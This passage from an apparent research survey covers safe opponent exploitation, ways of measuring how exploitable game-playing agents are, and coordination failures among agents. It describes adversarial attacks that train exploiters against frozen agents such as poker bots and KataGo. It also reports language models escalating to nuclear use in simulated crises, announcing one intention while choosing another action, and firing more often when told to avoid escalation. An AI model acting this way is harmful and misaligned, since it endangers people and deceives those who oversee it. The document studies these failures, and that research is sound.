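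In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues improved the results for the easier target, the minimax value, in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. They introduced a benchmark that gets harder when the opponent is less varied. It is the minimax value of a game in which the opponent can use only the policies it actually used. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the value of the best response to that policy. Their algorithm's regret grows as √K against a fixed opponent and as K^(2/3) in the worst case.

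In November, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the worst-case regret from K^(2/3) to √K, where K is the number of episodes. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm and sees the agent's policy for each episode before choosing its own. Over a million episodes, √K is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for K^(2/3).

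However, the full bound is H^(3/2) × S × √(AK), where S is the total number of states and A is the number of the agent's actions. With 10 steps, 10 possible states at each step and 10 actions, the bound is about 10,000√K. The agent can't fall short of the benchmark by more than 10 per episode, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first million episodes. Guaranteeing an average within 0.1 of the benchmark would take about 10 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

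The algorithm is also impractical to run. It keeps a list of candidate tables that predict future losses from every state, and in this example a million episodes could require up to 10^700 tables. Liu, Luo and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Unlike these algorithms, an agent that knows the game from the start and has an equilibrium policy can try to do better than V by exploiting the opponent's mistakes. But the opponent may be making those mistakes deliberately, to draw the agent into play that can be exploited in turn. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit some mistakes without giving up the guarantee. Jeary and Turrini (2023) report in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that the two had earlier conjectured that this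 was impossible.

The method keeps a running budget:

1. Start with a budget of zero.
2. Work out the best response to the current model of the opponent, and how far below V it could fall in the worst case. Play it if the budget covers that risk, and otherwise play the equilibrium policy.
3. After the round, add the amount by which the agent's expected result against the opponent's actual move was better than V, or subtract the shortfall. If part of the opponent's play stays hidden, assume the worst that fits what the agent saw.

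In the smuggling game, the equilibrium patrol watches the main road three nights in four and holds the smuggler to an average of 0.75 truckloads a night. If the game also has a footpath that can carry half a truckload, the equilibrium patrol never watches it, because a smuggler who uses it already moves 0.25 truckloads a night less than on either road. Using the footpath is the kind of mistake called a gift.

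If the smuggler keeps using the footpath, the patrol could catch him by watching it. But if he switched to the main road on the night it watched, he would get 3 truckloads through, 2.25 more than the value. The patrol therefore waits until it has received nine gifts of 0.25, which add up to 2.25. If he switches on the tenth night, he has moved 4.5 truckloads in the first nine nights and 3 on the tenth, an average of exactly 0.75 a night, which is the value.

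The budget counts expected results and excludes luck. Catching the smuggler on the main road adds nothing to it, because the equilibrium patrol already catches him there three times in four on average.

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no gifts. The uniform mixture averages 0 against every throw, so the budget never grows, and an agent can't safely exploit even an opponent who always throws rock. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) derives the exact trade-off in matching pennies. A player who trusts a belief enough to earn λ a round when it is right must risk losing λ a round when it is wrong.

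*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) lets the agent take a small, fixed risk from the start instead of waiting for gifts. It limits how much each policy may lose per hand, relative to V, against a best-responding opponent. The agent looks for statistically clear departures from equilibrium in the opponent's play and computes a counter-strategy. Before playing it, the agent calculates the best response to the whole strategy and rejects the strategy if the possible loss exceeds the limit. A bad model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its possible loss past the limit.

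In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, this earned 6.2 times as much as a more cautious method that waits for enough evidence before committing fully. A simpler method, which used the same estimates but mixed the equilibrium with a full best response to the model, had possible losses of 13.6 times the limit. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar floor to every policy the agent plays, including those used only to gather information.

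Li and Huang can check their strategies exactly because their games are small enough for a computer to search completely. In larger games, where nobody has an exact equilibrium, Jeary and Turrini guarantee only that the agent will do no worse than the guaranteed minimum of the approximate strategy it started with.

Safe exploitation also depends on correct payoffs. If the footpath can carry a full truckload, the nine supposed gifts were losses, and the smuggler has moved 12 truckloads in ten nights instead of 7.5. An opponent who knows what the agent undervalues could deliberately build up the agent's budget.

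### Losses that can't be undone

Multiplicative weights needs a game that repeats. With 10 actions and one round, its regret bound is 1.07, which is more than the agent could lose. After ten rounds, the bound is still 0.34 per round. A defender who chooses every hour which part of a network to inspect gets 8,760 rounds a year, so the guarantee could be useful there. A government that expects to fight one war could count each smaller decision in it as a round, but each decision affects how the enemy behaves later, and ordinary regret does not account for that effect.

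The payoffs also have to stay within a known range. If an agent can lose 1,000 times as much in one disaster as in an ordinary bad round, the bound is 1,000 times larger. In the example with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound per round would rise from 0.011 to about 11 times the loss in an ordinary bad round.

A good average can also hide a high risk of ruin. Suppose two sides have 10 units of resources each and fight over one unit at a time until one side has nothing left. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round has about a 12% chance of being wiped out. If both sides staked two units a round instead, the stronger side's expected gain per round would double, so maximising the average would favour the larger stakes, but its chance of being wiped out would rise to about 27%.

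Regret in Markov games does not count damage already done, even though the opponent can influence the state in which an episode begins. As with the Thompson-sampling agents, the benchmark starts from the position the agent has already reached, so a navy that has lost half its fleet and can no longer win the war can still have low regret for the rest of it.

No learning algorithm can remove this problem without prior information. If an agent must choose between two actions, one of which is fatal, and has no evidence about which, its worst-case chance of survival is at most 50%. Arora and colleagues cite Ryabko and Hutter's earlier proof that an agent can eventually learn to do well in environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes. Limiting the opponent's memory has much the same effect, because the opponent eventually forgets the agent's mistakes.

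*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) assumes instead that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret can then grow as slowly as √T. A rival with a secret red line violates this assumption, because moving a patrol one kilometre closer could change its response from a protest to an attack. The paper leaves open what general condition would make an opponent predictable enough to learn against, and whether the algorithms can be made efficient.

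A more useful theorem would bound policy regret and the chance of irreversible loss together. It would have to hold over the few rounds a real conflict allows, with an algorithm that an ordinary computer can run. The agent would also need to know some actions it can recover from, such as a fallback that has been safe before. A safety filter could then restrict it to those actions while it learned. But an opponent can change which actions are recoverable, for example by mining the harbour a fleet plans to retreat to, so the theorem would also have to assume a limit on how quickly the opponent can do that.

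## How exploitability is measured and what testing can verify

An agent that risks only what its opponent has given away needs to know how much it could lose, which requires calculating the best response to its policy. A computer can do this exactly in small games. In larger ones, developers have to attack the agent and measure how much they win, and the result depends heavily on the attack.

### Computing a best response exactly

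Suppose an agent and an attacker each put 1 chip in the pot. The attacker always holds a queen. The agent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, and the attacker can't see which. The agent can check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet another chip, in which case the attacker can call or fold. This agent always bets with a king and bets half the time with a jack. A program finds the best response like this:

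1. It works out how often the cards and the agent's choices lead to each situation. The agent bets with a king in 1/2 of all hands, bets with a jack in 1/4 and checks with a jack in 1/4.
2. It groups the situations that the attacker can't tell apart. After a bet, the attacker has to do the same thing against a king as against a jack.
3. For each group, it adds up what each action would earn and keeps the best. Calling loses 2 chips to a king and wins 2 from a jack, which comes to −2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = −0.5. Folding loses 1 chip either way, or −0.75 in total, so the attacker should call.
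4. It adds up the results back to the start of the game. The agent's checks are worth 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 to the attacker, for a total of −0.25.

The agent is therefore guaranteed an average of at least 0.25 chips a hand. It could guarantee 1/3 by betting with only a third of its jacks, so its exploitability is 1/12. In a large game nobody knows V, but it isn't needed if the players take turns in each seat, because the game is then even. The best response's average winnings over the two seats then equal the agent's exploitability.

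The program visits each state only once, but two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimated that a computer checking three billion states a second would take ten years. They reduced this to 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors, mainly by reusing work. For example, once the program has calculated how likely the agent is to have reached a point with each of its hands, it can reuse these probabilities for every hand the attacker might hold, up to 1,326 in total.

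Researchers could then measure how exploitable programs from the 2010 computer poker competition were. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, beat Hyperborean by about 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand. But a perfect attacker would win 300 thousandths per hand from Rockhopper and only 135 from Hyperborean.

The calculation also revealed a problem with training on a simplified game, as most of these programs did. As training continued, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in real hold'em it fell quickly and then slowly rose. A developer who measured only the simplified game would have seen steady progress.

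### Seven training methods, measured exactly

Rudolph and colleagues wrote best-response programs for five games that are large for exact calculation. One is a version of Liar's Dice. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 236 million and 29 billion states, and each exploitability calculation takes less than two minutes.

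They compared three ordinary policy gradient methods, similar to the training loop for Generals.io, with four methods that draw more heavily on game theory: one based on fictitious play, the original PSRO, one based on counterfactual regret, and the regularised method behind DeepNash. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with 3 random seeds each, then ran the best 5 settings with 10 new seeds each. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 processor hours.

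The policy gradient methods did best overall, and all performed about equally well. The fictitious-play method and DeepNash's method matched them in some cases but usually did worse. The regret-based method was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most. In one version of Hex, several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. So even when a method can find an equilibrium, there is no guarantee that the agent from a particular run has found one.

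Head-to-head results ranked the methods in much the same order as exploitability did, unlike in the poker competition. This is good evidence that simple self-play can produce policies that are hard to exploit, but Rudolph and colleagues don't claim it is conclusive. Four of their five games are quite similar, they tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and they stopped each run after 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* proves that regularised policy gradients converge, but developers still have to measure the exploitability of the network they train.

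### A cheap attack on strong poker programs

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, which gives the game more than 10^160 decision points. Nobody can visit them all. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a substitute called local best response, which looks only one action ahead:

1. After each of the agent's actions, the attacker uses the agent's own strategy to update the probability of every hand it could hold.
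2. For each bet the attacker is considering, it works out how often the agent would fold, and its own chance of winning if the agent stays in.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again.

This attacker plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than the true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

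The top three programs in the 2016 poker competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling attacked two of them and two older programs, and won more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from each. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand, so against its worst opponent, each program would have cut its losses by at least three-quarters by always folding.

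The same attack could also greatly underestimate how exploitable an agent was. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could bet from the start, but 5,062 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet. Waiting helped because it stopped the attack from placing large bets before it had much information about the agent's hand.

Another program had trained with complete information about the cards but only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An exact calculation put its exploitability at 90 thousandths per hand against an attacker with the same four options. Local best response lost 536 thousandths per hand when limited to those options, but won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. Those bets were legal, but the program's model of the game had left them out.

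No-limit poker programs that search during play have since beaten professionals and are much harder to exploit with local best response. But small losses to this attack don't limit how much the programs could lose to another opponent.

### Attackers that learn

Local best response uses rules of thumb from poker. Timbers and colleagues developed a more general attack called approximate best response. They freeze the agent and train an attacker against it, much as Wang and colleagues later did with KataGo.

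In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the true exploitability, their trained attacker found between 86% and nearly 100% of it. Its results varied more in no-limit hold'em with a few bet sizes, where it found 69% of the possible winnings against a player who always calls and 99% against one who acts at random. Local best response found 99% and 65% against the same two players, respectively.

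In chess, the trained attacker beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style agent but failed against later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game by chance, so it had nothing to learn from. The agent also couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The attacker's failure is therefore better evidence that the attack was weak than that the agent was hard to exploit.

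*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) compared three attacks on a later version of Slumbot, one of the 2016 poker programs. A trained attacker won 1.259 big blinds per hand, local best response won 1.388, and the paper's own method, which searches further ahead against the agent's fixed strategy, won 1.774. Slumbot's true exploitability must be at least about 1.774 big blinds per hand, and nobody knows how much higher it is.

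### One exploiter against every training method

If population training produced much more robust agents, a newly trained exploiter should have trouble beating them. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes a direct test of this, first published in 2024, that used the video game Street Fighter II. Ding and three co-authors trained agents with five multi-agent methods, froze the highest-rated agent from each, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They also attacked an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

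Separate agents played on the left and right of the screen, so each cell contains two figures. An exploiter should win about 50% of its games against an equilibrium policy.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not listed | not listed | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning side by side | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
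| The same, learning at different speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO produced the highest-rated agents, but they were barely harder to exploit than the others. Win rates varied by up to 5 percentage points between seeds, so most of the differences in the last column could be due to the seed. League training used about 14 times as many steps as the simplest method but did not clearly improve the worst case.

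The agents could defend against many attacks, but human players also beat them fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. People can look for general misunderstandings of this kind, and they need far fewer games than a learning program does.

This result is evidence against the view that variety alone makes agents robust, but the agents were not superhuman. The game's built-in opponent, rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, could beat most of them. The league was also far smaller than AlphaStar's, so a larger one might do better.

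### What a run of clean games can verify

Suppose an agent plays 300 test games without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n games without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n with the same confidence, so it takes about three million such games to show that an agent fails less than once in a million.

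This only holds for opponents drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one player in 10,000 knows a trick that always beats the agent. A random sample of 300 players has a 97% chance of including nobody who knows it. The tester's conclusion is still correct for randomly chosen players, because the agent loses to only 0.01% of them, but it doesn't apply to an opponent who knows the trick.

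An enemy with a copy of the agent can search in private for a strategy that beats it. If one strategy in 10,000 works, trying strategies at random takes 10,000 attempts on average, and the enemy can then use the successful one in every real contest. Training an adversary is a faster way to search.

Testers can instead sample attacks by training, say, 20 attackers from different random seeds. If all 20 fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of attackers trained in the same way would succeed. But if the true figure were 14%, an enemy who also trained 20 attackers would have a 95% chance of getting at least one that worked. An enemy with a better method or a larger budget might have an even higher chance.

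Sampling is much better at confirming a weakness than at ruling one out. If an attacker wins 90 of 100 games, its true win rate is almost certainly above 80%, and the agent's worst case is at least that bad no matter how many other opponents it beats. But the tester has to run the games again after any retraining.

### What proofs about neural networks cover

In a game small enough to search, computing an exact best response proves the most that any opponent can win on average, as it does for Cepheus. But Cepheus's policy is an 11-terabyte table rather than a neural network, and current proofs about neural networks are much narrower.

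Most of the tools that Marzari and colleagues survey check single decisions, such as whether a boat's neural network could ever steer left near the coast. Only three of the methods they list cover more than one step.

Many verifiers track ranges of values through the network. Suppose a network's score for attacking equals one neuron's output minus another's, and both outputs equal an input x between 0 and 1. The true score is always 0. A verifier that tracks each neuron separately bounds each output between 0 and 1, so it puts the score between −1 and 1. Splitting the inputs at x = 0.5 and checking each half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5.

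Splitting the inputs more finely gives tighter bounds, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. The touchdown robots' safety filter takes 62 inputs, and halving each one's range just once would give about 4.6 × 10^18 pieces. Better tools track how neurons depend on each other and split only where it helps, but the worst case is still exponential.

The benchmarks in the survey are therefore modest, and include small networks that avoid aircraft collisions, balance a pole or land a simulated spacecraft. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all inputs that led to a forbidden choice. A probabilistic method mapped about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with a small error.

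*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) gives an example of a proof about a whole game, a toy version of Pong in which a player moves a paddle to stop a ball from leaving the bottom of the screen. The goal is to prove that the player never misses. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The proof is practical when the policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, but difficult when it is a neural network. The model replaces the opposing paddle with a wall, so no opponent is trying to make the player miss.

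Verifying an agent against a strategic opponent is an open problem. Marzari and colleagues define multi-agent verification only for cooperative teams, and note that strategic opponents would change both what a proof means and how hard it is to find. Most existing methods also need an accurate model of how the world responds to each action.

Memory also makes agents harder to verify. In games with hidden information, agents often carry an internal state from one move to the next, and a verifier has to cover every internal state that could arise in play. Current methods can't reliably separate these from impossible states, so they may report failures that can't happen.

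Narrow proofs can still be useful, as long as the input means what the engineer thinks it means. For example, a proof that a network never fires when its identification signal is "friend" holds against every opponent, so the network also won't fire at an opponent who has learned to fake that signal.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Exploitability alone can't distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play from a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. In their Go experiments, the attacker always succeeded eventually, but it took much longer to learn the exploit when the agent searched more.

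Developers could use this to test much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about self-play. Let D be the cost of training an agent, and A the lowest cost at which anyone can train an attacker that wins 90% of its games against it. Suppose A grows in proportion to D^k:

- If k is 1.5, spending 100 times as much on the agent makes it 1,000 times as expensive to attack, so a well-funded defender can eventually price attackers out.
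- If k is 0.5, the same spending makes the attack only 10 times as expensive, and each improvement leaves the defender relatively worse off.

Nobody has measured k for a strong self-play agent. Tseng and colleagues' successful attacks on KataGo and its hardened versions used between 5% and 26% as much compute as the defenders' training. But those programs differed in their defences as well as their training compute, so the figures don't show how A changes with D.

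To measure k, experimenters could train agents by one method at several budgets, with several seeds each, and test every agent against different kinds of attacker. They should record a failed attack as "needs a larger budget than we used", not as evidence of safety. They could also try the attackers first on games like those of Rudolph and colleagues, where an exact calculation would show how much exploitability each attacker misses. Repeating this for plain self-play, regularised self-play and league training would show whether any of them makes k larger than 1.

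A person can sometimes copy a known exploit with almost no effort, so the experimenters should measure how hard it is to adapt an old attack to a retrained agent, as well as how hard it is to develop the first one.

They should then give the attackers moves that the agent never trained against, like the extra bet sizes that exposed weaknesses in the four-option poker program.

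## Conflicts with several sides or partly shared interests

Exploitability assumes an opponent who gains whatever the agent loses. Most real enemies share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, such as nuclear war, and many conflicts have more than two sides. In these games, an equilibrium policy may not guarantee a useful minimum payoff, even if the rules are fixed and everyone knows them.

### The game of chicken

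Two drivers head straight at each other. Each can dare, by driving on, or yield, by swerving. Your score comes first in each cell.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| You dare | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver dares with probability q, daring earns you (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q on average, and yielding earns you −q. These are equal at q = 0.1. So if both drivers dare 10% of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and each averages −0.1.

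Against a driver who always dares, this equilibrium policy averages

0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

Always yielding never scores below −1, which is a better worst case than the equilibrium policy's. An opponent that always dares loses nothing by harming the equilibrium player, since it averages 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, the same as it would get by playing the equilibrium.

Committing in advance also works differently here. In the smuggling game, the patrol could publish its probabilities without losing or gaining anything. In chicken, if one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other's best response is to yield, so the first driver wins a point. An agent that quickly learns the best response to its opponent is therefore easy to exploit this way. If both drivers lock their wheels at the same moment, both lose 10.

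Chicken has two more equilibria, in which one driver always dares and the other always yields. Suppose one self-play run settles on the northbound driver daring, and another on the southbound driver daring. Neither run produces a crash in its own tests. But if you pair the northbound driver from the first run with the southbound driver from the second, they crash every time. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium policies from different runs still get at least their guaranteed minimum payoffs when paired.

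### A third player

Adding a third player can remove the guarantee even when the players' scores always sum to zero. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each point at one of the others. If two point at each other, they gain 1 each and the third loses 2. Otherwise nobody scores. In one equilibrium, Ann and Bob point at each other, so Ann gains 1 every round. But if Bob and Carol come from a training run in which they formed the pair, Ann loses 2 every round whatever she does, so no strategy can guarantee her more than the worst score in the game.

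Some games with several players limit how much an agent can lose by meeting unfamiliar agents. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) identifies games that nearly split into two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players. Let δ measure how far the game is from such a split, and γ how far an equilibrium of the whole game can be from an equilibrium of each two-player game. With n players, an agent trained by self-play can then lose at most about (n − 1)γ + 2δ by meeting partners and opponents from other training runs.

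The paper applies this to a three-player toy version of the card game Hanabi, in which one player's signal tells the other two what to do. With γ close to 0 and δ at 0.5, the formula gives a maximum loss of about 1 point. Thirty runs of CFR from different starting points produced incompatible signals, and the actual worst loss matched the formula. A low maximum loss would support using self-play in a given conflict, but calculating it requires a complete table of every player's payoffs.

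### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support a neighbour's attack, but the support is wasted unless the neighbour attacks where the supporter expected. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's plans from the orders alone. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn.

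*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without any human games. At each position, DORA approximates an equilibrium over a short list of promising orders, then searches for better orders to add to the list. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. The paper proves that an idealised form of the method reaches an equilibrium in such two-player games, but the proof doesn't cover the full seven-player game.

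The seven-player results depended on the mix of agents in the game. When six copies of DORA played one agent that had learned from human games, that agent did extremely badly. When one DORA played six such agents, DORA underperformed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play may have reached an equilibrium that is incompatible with the way people usually play, though these tests did not include people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports the same pattern in an earlier self-play agent, which got stronger among self-play agents and weaker among imitators of humans.

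Bakhtin and colleagues point out, however, that similar methods had already produced strong play in six-player poker, where allies are much less useful.

The 2022 paper repairs the problem by anchoring the agent to human play. It first trains a network to imitate people, then looks for the policy π that maximises

(expected value of π's actions) − λ · KL(π, imitation policy)

This resembles the pull towards a "magnet" in regularised self-play, except that the magnet is a model of human behaviour. A large λ makes the agent play like a person, and a small one lets it depart from human habits when doing so earns a higher reward. In chicken, if southbound drivers usually yielded in the recorded data, the penalty would steer training towards that convention and away from the one in which northbound drivers yield.

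In a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 human players, two agents trained with this repair had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. But the method needs a large record of human play, which exists for Diplomacy but not for nuclear crises. It also doesn't guarantee a minimum result. The agent does well among people who play roughly as people have played before, but an unusual coalition could still defeat it badly.

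### Private conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi the players have no conflict, so the full game shows the coordination problem by itself. The team scores up to 25 points by building five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank.

Self-play agents learn to give hints extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play its leftmost card. This works when both players know the code. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that training runs with similar final scores could learn very different conventions, so an agent's score when playing with itself does not show which conventions it uses.

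Self-play agents can score lower when they play with agents from other training runs. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a leading self-play agent averaged 23.99 points with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. The paper's alternative, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for one of the partners during training, so agents can't give "blue" a private meaning when a partner may see the same cards as red. In a preliminary test with people who knew the game but weren't experts, the other-play agent did significantly better than the self-play agent.

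Relabelling works in Hanabi because the designers know that the colours are interchangeable. Nobody has a list of interchangeable signals for a crisis between two states. Recalling an ambassador and moving an aircraft carrier are both signals, but they aren't interchangeable, and their meanings depend on the history between the states.

Language models can also have this problem, even though they have read how people play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) records a failure between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. The team had one life left and had already played the yellow 1. GPT-5.2 held a red 1 that it could play and a useless second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had already marked as a 1. Gemini hinted "1", which pointed to both cards, and reasoned that its partner would play the newly marked card, the red 1.

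GPT-5.2 instead followed a convention common among human players, that nobody gives a hint about a useless card, so it concluded that both cards were playable and chose the wrong one. Each model reasoned sensibly from its own assumption about what a hint means. Two states could misread a military signal in the same way, even if each reasoned sensibly from its own assumptions.

### Language models in simulated crises

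Since 2024, several teams have had language models play political leaders in open-ended or partly open-ended crises. Most were general-purpose models that had not been trained by self-play on these games, so the results are evidence about how language models behave in loosely defined conflicts, but only indirect evidence about self-play.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model control all eight nations in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear attack. A second model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences for everyone. The team scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three scenarios.

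All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without any attack. In some simulations, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the team found no pattern that could predict these jumps. The four models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks, which made up 0 to 0.21% of their actions in the scenario without an initial attack. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without such training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

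*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses models that are now old, and most later studies use newer ones, but it remains useful because it includes people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and language models simulated teams of six in the same crisis. The study compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each of 21 possible actions. The difference was not statistically significant on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

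The remaining differences were systematic. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting, although all the models leaned towards holding fire unless fired upon. Making the simulated players "pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. When the team added presidential instructions that included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. An operator who relied on such instructions to restrain a model could get the opposite result.

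### The same crisis, different advice

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) removed the list of actions and let five models write their own recommendations. They sampled 20 answers to the same prompt and scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words in a text with synonyms typically gives a score of 0.08 against the original, and changing its meaning gives 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a real difference in content.

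All five models exceeded that level. In one pair of answers, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer in the first, but in the second it recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising crews to use flares and sound cannons. Lowering the sampling randomness reduced the differences between answers but didn't remove them. Even with randomness switched off, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the advice.

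Newer models are also inconsistent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy, five times each. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%).

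Inconsistency isn't always a fault, since equilibrium policies are often random too. But those policies randomise with specific probabilities that one can calculate from the payoffs. Nobody has shown that a language model's variation comes from such a calculation, and the effect of rewording suggests that much of it doesn't. This variation makes one run of a crisis a very poor predictor of the next.

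### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. A turn works like this:

1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
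3. It announces an intention, then privately chooses an action, which can be different. The 30 options run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The program reveals both actions at once and updates the balance of territory and forces. Nuclear-level actions sometimes trigger an accident that pushes them further up the ladder, and only the side responsible learns that it was an accident.

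At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

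The games also show how a good forecast can fail. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder that goes up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. Before the last turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

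Only some scenarios had a deadline, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. Still, an opponent's long record of restraint was a poor predictor of what it would do when about to lose.

In a scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use and ended after 19 turns. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only through self-play would not have seen this escalation. Each result comes from a single game, so the comparison shows that such a gap can occur but not how common it is.

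### Where the escalation comes from

The critics object to what these games reward. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins outright. Payne describes territory as a stand-in for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides lose forces in the fighting, but the winning condition is closer to a zero-sum game than to chicken, where a collision harms both players far more than either could gain by winning. Such a scoring rule encourages escalation, which partly explains why escalation is frequent.

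The rule can't be the whole explanation, because every model had the same rule. GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons without a deadline but always used them with one, while Claude used them often either way.

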